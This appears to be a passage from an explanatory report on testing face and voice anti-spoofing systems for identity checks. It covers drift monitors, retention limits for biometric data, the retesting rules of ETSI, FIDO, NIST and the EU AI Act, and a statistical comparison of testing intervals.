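Genuine recordings cause many of the alerts. Prokeš and colleagues found that genuine speech also differed from the reference, presumably because of different audio compression and recording conditions, so alert rates were high even on the benchmark a detector had trained on. The system also made some wrong decisions without an alert. When the 2019 detectors processed ASVspoof 5, this happened on 3.7% and 3.4% of recordings, and nearly all of these were genuine speech that the detector rejected.

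### The same idea for faces

The closest equivalent for faces is CA-FAS, a PAD method from *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (Long, Zhang and Shan, 2024). It measures each selfie's distance to the nearest of three references, for live faces, prints and screen replays, and refers distant selfies to a person. Unlike the speech monitor, it has to be part of the detector's training, so an operator cannot add it to an already purchased product.

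Long and colleagues trained CA-FAS on four datasets of prints and replays and tested it on four others with different cameras and surroundings, some of which also included masks. The average of its two error rates was 16.1% on all images, 12.7% after they set aside the 30% that were least familiar, 8.8% after 50%, and 5.4% after 70%. Masks generally looked less familiar than prints and replays, as the researchers had hoped. Paper masks looked more familiar than other masks, probably because they are themselves printed faces.

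A detector's own certainty was a less reliable guide. On WMCA, one of the test datasets, another published detector had an error of 19.0% on all images but 38.2% on the 30% with the highest certainty. On the same test, CA-FAS's error fell from 18.0% to 4.7%.

Genuine faces caused false alerts here too. On WMCA, where some images have a plain green background, live faces looked less familiar than attacks. Other unfamiliar images had strong light from one side, odd backgrounds or tilted heads, all of which an ordinary customer could produce at home. The researchers also chose their cut-off from the test images, because a fixed one could have classed a whole dataset as unfamiliar. An operator could get that result when first switching on such a monitor.

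Because attacks are rare, most of the selfies a face monitor flagged would not be attacks. Suppose 100 of a million monthly checks were attacks, and the monitor flagged 5% of the checks, including every attack. Reviewers would get about 50,000 selfies, of which one in 500 was an attack. Any attacks a monitor missed would tend to be the most dangerous, because it relies on the same internal representation as the detector. If that representation places a mask among the live faces, the detector accepts the mask and the monitor does not flag it.

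### Limits on keeping face data

Operators often learn of fraud after they have deleted the selfie. Under ANSSI's 96-hour limit, a French provider that discovers a fraudulent account three months later can no longer look at the image or run it through a newer version of the software. NIST sets no single retention period, but it requires identity services to obtain explicit consent for using biometrics and to publish a default retention period and a deletion process. It also recommends that they delete a person's biometric data on request unless a law or policy prevents it.

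An operator can usually keep the decision, both scores, the phone model and the software version for longer, although these are still personal data while they are linked to an account. With them it can at least check whether several fraudulent accounts came from the same phone model or the same week. A drift monitor needs little storage, because its references are averages and spreads and it doesn't need a selfie's internal representation after calculating the distances. The operator should then discard that representation, which may itself count as biometric data.

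### From a signal to a test

A signal is most useful for deciding when to test and what to include. Suppose the invented bank sees rejections on one phone model fall from 3% to 1% on the day of a server update, a change customers would not complain about. The testers can run stored samples through the old and new versions the same day, then present the fixed attacks on that phone. If the fraud team instead confirms that three accounts were opened with what looks like the same kind of mask, the testers can add that kind to the refreshed set and try it on both versions to find out whether the weakness is new.

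When a cluster of unfamiliar selfies appears, a reviewer should look at them before the bank stages a test attack. If the reviewer opens 50 and finds people in winter hats, the selfies probably come from honest users, and the bank may want to check how often it mistakes such users for attackers (its BPCER). If several show the same stiff-looking face, they may be real attacks, and the bank should test the system urgently.

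The bank should write down these triggers, with numbers, before it needs them. It should also keep to its test schedule when nothing triggers, because the log would also show a quiet month if 19 more attacks had succeeded. Staging a few attacks a week and tracking the results on a CUSUM chart would reveal such an increase much sooner, because the testers know how many attacks they made.

Test rounds can also show how far to trust the signals. In its second round, the bank's service accepted 28 attacks from the fixed set and 27 with the half-face covering. If a drift monitor had flagged 25 of the 28 but only 2 of the 27, the bank would know not to rely on it to catch attacks with the half-face covering.

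## Rules on when testing must be repeated

A bank can decide for itself when to repeat testing, but many services must also follow external rules. Those rules require a new test on a set date, after a product change, or after news of a new attack. A set date is easy to enforce but does not account for what has happened since the last test. A rule about product changes does not trigger a test of a system that nobody updates, even if a new mask gets past it. A rule about new attacks covers that case, but only if somebody notices the attack and decides that it matters.

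### Europe's two-year rule

*Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), covers services that establish who an applicant is, including those that compare an identity document with a video of the applicant's face. It requires an accredited laboratory to evaluate the service's presentation attack detection (PAD) by the end of 2026 and to repeat the evaluation at least every two years. The same deadline and interval apply to injection attack detection, which the laboratory tests under the European specification from November 2024.

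For presentation attack detection (PAD), the laboratory must use ISO/IEC 19989-3 instead of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard used for most vendors' test letters. ISO/IEC 19989-3 applies the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. A letter from iBeta therefore does not meet this requirement, even if no attack succeeded in its tests.

Between laboratory visits, the provider must still use ISO/IEC 30107-3 to test its PAD "systematically" against updated data. It must also state goals for APCER and BPCER that at least match industry best practice, and revise them as it learns about new threats. Test results must meet the APCER goal, but meeting the BPCER goal is only recommended. ETSI sets no number for either goal because it expects the technology to improve quickly.

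ETSI also requires providers to keep presentation attack detection constantly updated, regardless of the laboratory's results. The version in use may therefore differ from the evaluated one within weeks. The clause on capturing faces doesn't require providers to send an updated version back to the laboratory before the next scheduled evaluation, so their own tests have to cover updates made between evaluations. ETSI doesn't specify how often providers must run these tests to be testing "systematically".

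Even the two-year interval is a little ambiguous. A provider that counts in calendar years could arguably have one evaluation in January 2027 and the next in December 2029, almost three years later. An auditor may not accept that reading, but the wording "within 24 months" would have ruled it out.

### Who has to follow the standard

An ETSI specification is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the relevant part of the ETSI standard compulsory from 19 August 2027 for qualified trust service providers, the supervised companies that issue, for example, the certificates behind legally recognised electronic signatures. They must follow it when they verify the identity of someone who is to receive a qualified certificate or a qualified electronic attestation, such as a digital proof of a professional qualification.

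Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, gives these providers' deadline as the end of 2026, which is the date in the ETSI standard. The Commission's regulation starts almost eight months later, in August 2027, to allow time for audits. Providers can't wait until then to book a laboratory, because ETSI's deadline for the first evaluation will have passed. A provider that had its PAD evaluated in mid-2025 will already be due for a second evaluation by August 2027.

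The European Commission also applied the two-year cycle to the provider's checks on physical identity documents. A laboratory or national authority must test these checks by 19 August 2027 and every two years after that. The checks matter for face recognition because the matcher compares the selfie with the photo in the document. If an impostor uses a forged document with their own photo, their live face may match it, and PAD has no presentation attack to detect.

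The rules also cover a second group, providers of remote enrolment for the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app in which people will keep official credentials. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reported that a regulation passed in April 2026 refers to the European injection standard for this enrolment, and that providers will need certification at the standard's High level. ETSI also asks for High certification when a service aims for Extended, its stricter grade of identity proofing. For the Baseline grade, it asks for Substantial, the level below High.

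The standard also covers companies that sell identity checks to trust service providers. According to Biometric Update's *ETSI defines EUDI Wallet ecosystem’s trust infrastructure with standards rollout*, certification to it allows biometric companies to work for these providers. The invented bank would not fall under the Commission's regulation merely because it opens accounts with a selfie. If it buys its checks from one of these companies, its supplier will have regular laboratory evaluations, but the bank still has to ask whether the evaluated version and thresholds are the ones it uses.

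### FIDO's rules on changes

The FIDO Alliance has more detailed rules on what happens when a product changes. The policy that the FIDO Alliance (2023) published for biometric certification offers three routes:

- Derivative certification is for a new product built on a certified one. The vendor declares that nothing the laboratory tested has changed, FIDO reviews the declaration, and the new product gets its own certificate without another attack test.
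- Delta certification is for a certified product that the vendor has changed and wants to keep certified. It can involve anything from a written justification to a limited retest.
- New certification means going through the whole process again.

The FIDO Alliance uses the term "recertification" in a separate programme for authenticators, the devices and software that people use to log in. It sorts changes into non-interfering, minor and major, and only a major change, such as a new cryptographic algorithm, leads to recertification. Several minor changes in one update can count as a major one. Counting minor changes together would also suit PAD, because a vendor can replace most of a detector through a series of small updates.

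Within biometrics, the rules for components of login devices differ from those for face verification in remote identity checks. The vendor of a login component agrees in advance on a list of permitted changes, and any other change must go through delta certification first. If a major software update affects matching, the laboratory reruns the data from its earlier test, provided the vendor has never received that data. Replaying stored samples can't reveal a weakness to a new attack.

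The FIDO Alliance sorts these software changes by their effect on matching and has no category for an update that changes only PAD. Yet retraining can make a detector miss attacks it used to catch, even when the matcher stays the same. A careful laboratory would presumably ask about this, but the policy doesn't require it to.

For remote identity checks, the vendor has to write an impact report after a significant software update or after somebody identifies a vulnerability. FIDO's secretariat then decides whether the change needs no test, a delta certification or a new certification. Because the report comes after the update, a vendor can release an urgent fix without waiting for a laboratory, but operators may run an untested version for some time. The policy sets no deadline for the report.

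If FIDO learns of a problem, it can also suspend a certificate after giving the vendor at least 30 days' notice. It does not announce the suspension, but it removes the product from its public list until the vendor completes a delta certification. After more than 180 days, it can revoke the certificate. An operator that only has a copy of the certificate from when it signed the contract would not see these changes, so it should check the list regularly.

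FIDO can change its requirements without a transition period in response to a widespread threat. But the new version applies only to new and delta certifications. FIDO explains that products certified under an old version do not become untrustworthy when that version ends. This is reasonable for a minor revision but harder to defend after an emergency change, because the products already certified are the ones people are using.

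### How long a certificate lasts

FIDO's face verification certificates expire. Under the 2023 policy, the vendor needs a new certification three years after the first one and has a six-month grace period to complete it. A delta certification in the meantime doesn't change the expiry date. For login components, the policy doesn't list an expiry date among the contents of a certificate.

For example, the laboratory Ingenium evaluated iProov's Dynamic Liveness on 27 June 2024, and the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued the product's certificate on 24 July 2024. The certificate expires on 24 January 2028, three and a half years after it was issued, so the date apparently includes the grace period. By then, the laboratory's results will be almost 43 months old.

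iProov's software had a good result, with an IAPAR of 0.00%. The FIDO Alliance lists that result for version 9.0.3. If iProov released a significantly changed version in 2025, it would have to send FIDO an impact report. But a bank can't tell from the expiry date whether that happened, so it has to compare the version it runs with the one on the list.

The list gives Candour, a Finnish vendor, the same expiry date as iProov. But FIDO issued Candour's certificate on 13 December 2024, according to its certificate number. Three years later would be December 2027, and the grace period would last until June 2028. The listed date matches neither and may be a copying error.

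The rules may also have changed since FIDO certified iProov against version 4.0 of the requirements. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 as active, along with a separate certification policy for face verification. A vendor preparing a renewal should work from these newer documents.

### Tests that vendors repeat by choice

Most test letters have no expiry date and do not require another test, so a vendor can decide when an update needs one. It can order a partial retest, as VU Security did from iBeta in 2026. A partial test after each important update is probably more useful than a full test of a version that customers stopped using a year ago.

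Some vendors have their systems tested again, as Innovatrics did in 2026 to renew its Level 2 result. Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* reported that BixeLab presented its Level 3 test of the vendor Aware as an example of how repeated evaluations build assurance.

Other vendors leave long gaps between tests. FaceTec's summary lists no tests in the 52 months up to June 2023, a period in which a two-year rule would have required two. Vendors that renew voluntarily expect to pass, so their results are weak evidence of how well products in general resist attacks over time.

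### NIST's limits for PAD

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require PAD for remote identity checks that use biometrics, with an IAPAR below 0.07 in a test that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3. Independent bodies must test the service's recognition and attack detection algorithms "periodically". The section on biometrics doesn't define the word, so a provider could argue for testing every year or every five years.

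The provider must also assess performance in conditions substantially similar to real use, including the devices customers are expected to have, and publish the results. NIST recommends, but does not require, that the provider run its own tests of its biometric algorithms whenever the vendor updates them.

To address new threats, the provider must monitor how well its fraud checks work. NIST also recommends periodic independent tests of these checks, for example by a team that plays the attacker. Organisations that rely on the provider must periodically review its fraud programme. Because logs contain little about successful attacks, the recommended tests are likely to reveal more about PAD than the required monitoring.

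NIST's rules for logging in to an existing account are looser. They require PAD for face recognition but only recommend an IAPAR below 0.07. A system with PAD that meets the requirements may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it imposes a delay, compared with five without such PAD. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 30% chance of getting in within five attempts and a 52% chance within ten. So if an update weakens PAD, the operator should also reconsider the number of attempts it allows.

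NIST wrote these rules for federal services, but others use them too. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turns each volume into criteria that an assessor can check. An assessor has to decide what counts as periodic, and that decision may matter more in practice than the guideline. The guidelines change slowly. The previous major revision dates from 2017, and according to NIST, the new one took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments.

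### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor AI systems it classes as high-risk after selling them, but this leaves out most of the face checks that banks and phones run. In the 2024 text, high-risk biometric systems include remote identification, such as a watchlist camera, but exclude systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The exclusion covers phone unlocking and the comparison of a selfie with a passport photo.

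A service that also searches each new selfie against all its existing customers, to catch people who enrol twice, does more than confirm that people are who they claim to be. But the Act limits "remote" identification to cases where people don't actively take part, and taking a selfie is active participation. The operator of such a service probably needs legal advice.

The vendor of a system on the list must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include resistance to attack. The Act doesn't require the vendor to stage attacks. When a concealment attack succeeds at a watchlist camera, the only sign is a missing alert, so a vendor that relied on operating data alone would learn almost nothing about concealment.

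The 2024 text also contains the other two triggers. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Any certificate issued by an outside assessment body is valid for at most four years for systems of this kind.

None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for high-risk biometric systems and attributes the delay partly to late standards. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

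Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market on the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. If a casino installed a watchlist system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the monitoring duty would never apply to that system.

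| Rule | Date | Product change | New threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Laboratory evaluation at least every second year | No separate laboratory trigger | Revise goals and update PAD |
| FIDO Alliance, remote identity checks | New certification after 3 years, plus 6 months' grace | Impact report after a significant update | Impact report after a vulnerability |
| FIDO Alliance, login components | No expiry date listed | Delta or new certification | Possible suspension |
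| NIST, identity checks | "Periodically" | Own tests recommended | Monitoring required, attack exercises recommended |
| AI Act, watchlists | Certificate lasts at most 4 years | New assessment after a substantial modification | Monitoring by the vendor |
| iBeta letter | None | Vendor's choice | Vendor's choice |

### Is two years too long?

If a weakness appears at a random moment between two tests, the next test comes half an interval later on average. That is 12 months with a test every two years and about six and a half weeks with a quarterly test. In the earlier example, where 19 extra attacks a month succeeded after an update, this would mean an average of 228 extra successes before the next test with testing every two years, and about 29 with quarterly testing.

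This assumes that the next test always finds the weakness. If T is the interval and d is the chance that any one test finds it, and each test is independent, the average wait is:

T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − d) ÷ d = T × (1 ÷ d − ½)

The first term is the wait for the next test, and the second adds a full interval for every test that misses.

| Interval | Average wait if every test finds it | Average wait if 80% do |
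|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3.5 years | 21 months | 31.5 months |

The assumption of a random moment fits new attacks fairly well, since nobody knows when a shop will start selling a better mask. It doesn't fit updates, because the vendor knows the date of each one and, if it tells the operator, the operator can replay stored samples the same day. The length of the interval therefore matters most for new attacks, but a shorter interval helps only if the laboratory tests the new attack. A laboratory that repeated only the species from its last visit would miss the new mask whether it returned after three months or two years.

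A certification test can also miss a rise in the success rate of attacks it includes, because it compares the result with a limit and not with the previous result. Suppose an update raises the true success rate of one attack species from 1% to 5%. Under FIDO's limit of 7%, a product tested with 150 attacks passes if at most ten succeed. The chance of that is about 87%, so most products with this change would keep their certificates. An operator that wants to detect the rise has to ask for the number of successful attacks in the tests before and after the update.

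More frequent laboratory tests would be expensive. Laboratories rarely publish prices, but the hours required give a rough idea of the cost. The hypothetical bank's round of 1,350 attacks took 45 hours, so four rounds a year would take 180 hours, or about a tenth of one employee's working time, not counting the time needed to recruit volunteers and make artefacts. A large bank can afford this, but a small identity company that has to pay an accredited laboratory for PAD and injection tests might not be able to afford eight times as many evaluations.

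Laboratories may also lack capacity. CLR Labs received its accreditation in 2026, the year of ETSI's deadline. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the company calls itself the first biometric laboratory in Europe accredited by a European national body. Other laboratories have accreditation from elsewhere, so providers don't all have to use CLR Labs. But if many providers wait until the last months of 2026, their second evaluations will all fall due around the end of 2028. A provider could avoid the queue by renewing six months early, but this would shorten the interval between its evaluations.

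An operator doesn't need a laboratory for every test, and it can detect a rise sooner with the same number of attacks by spreading them out. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% with 80% power takes about 224 attacks per species in each round. With a round every two years, the rise goes undetected for 18 months on average. If the operator instead spreads those 224 attacks over the two years, at nine or ten a month, and tracks them on the CUSUM chart with an alarm level of 3, it detects the rise after about 63 attacks on average, which takes less than seven months. A false alarm occurs about once in ten years.

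The calculation assumes that attacks are independent and that the normal rate is well established, and it ignores the work of setting up a small test every month. The results would also come from the operator's own staff, who may be biased toward favorable results. An accredited evaluation every two years is a useful check on the staff's results, especially if the laboratory repeats some of the operator's attacks.
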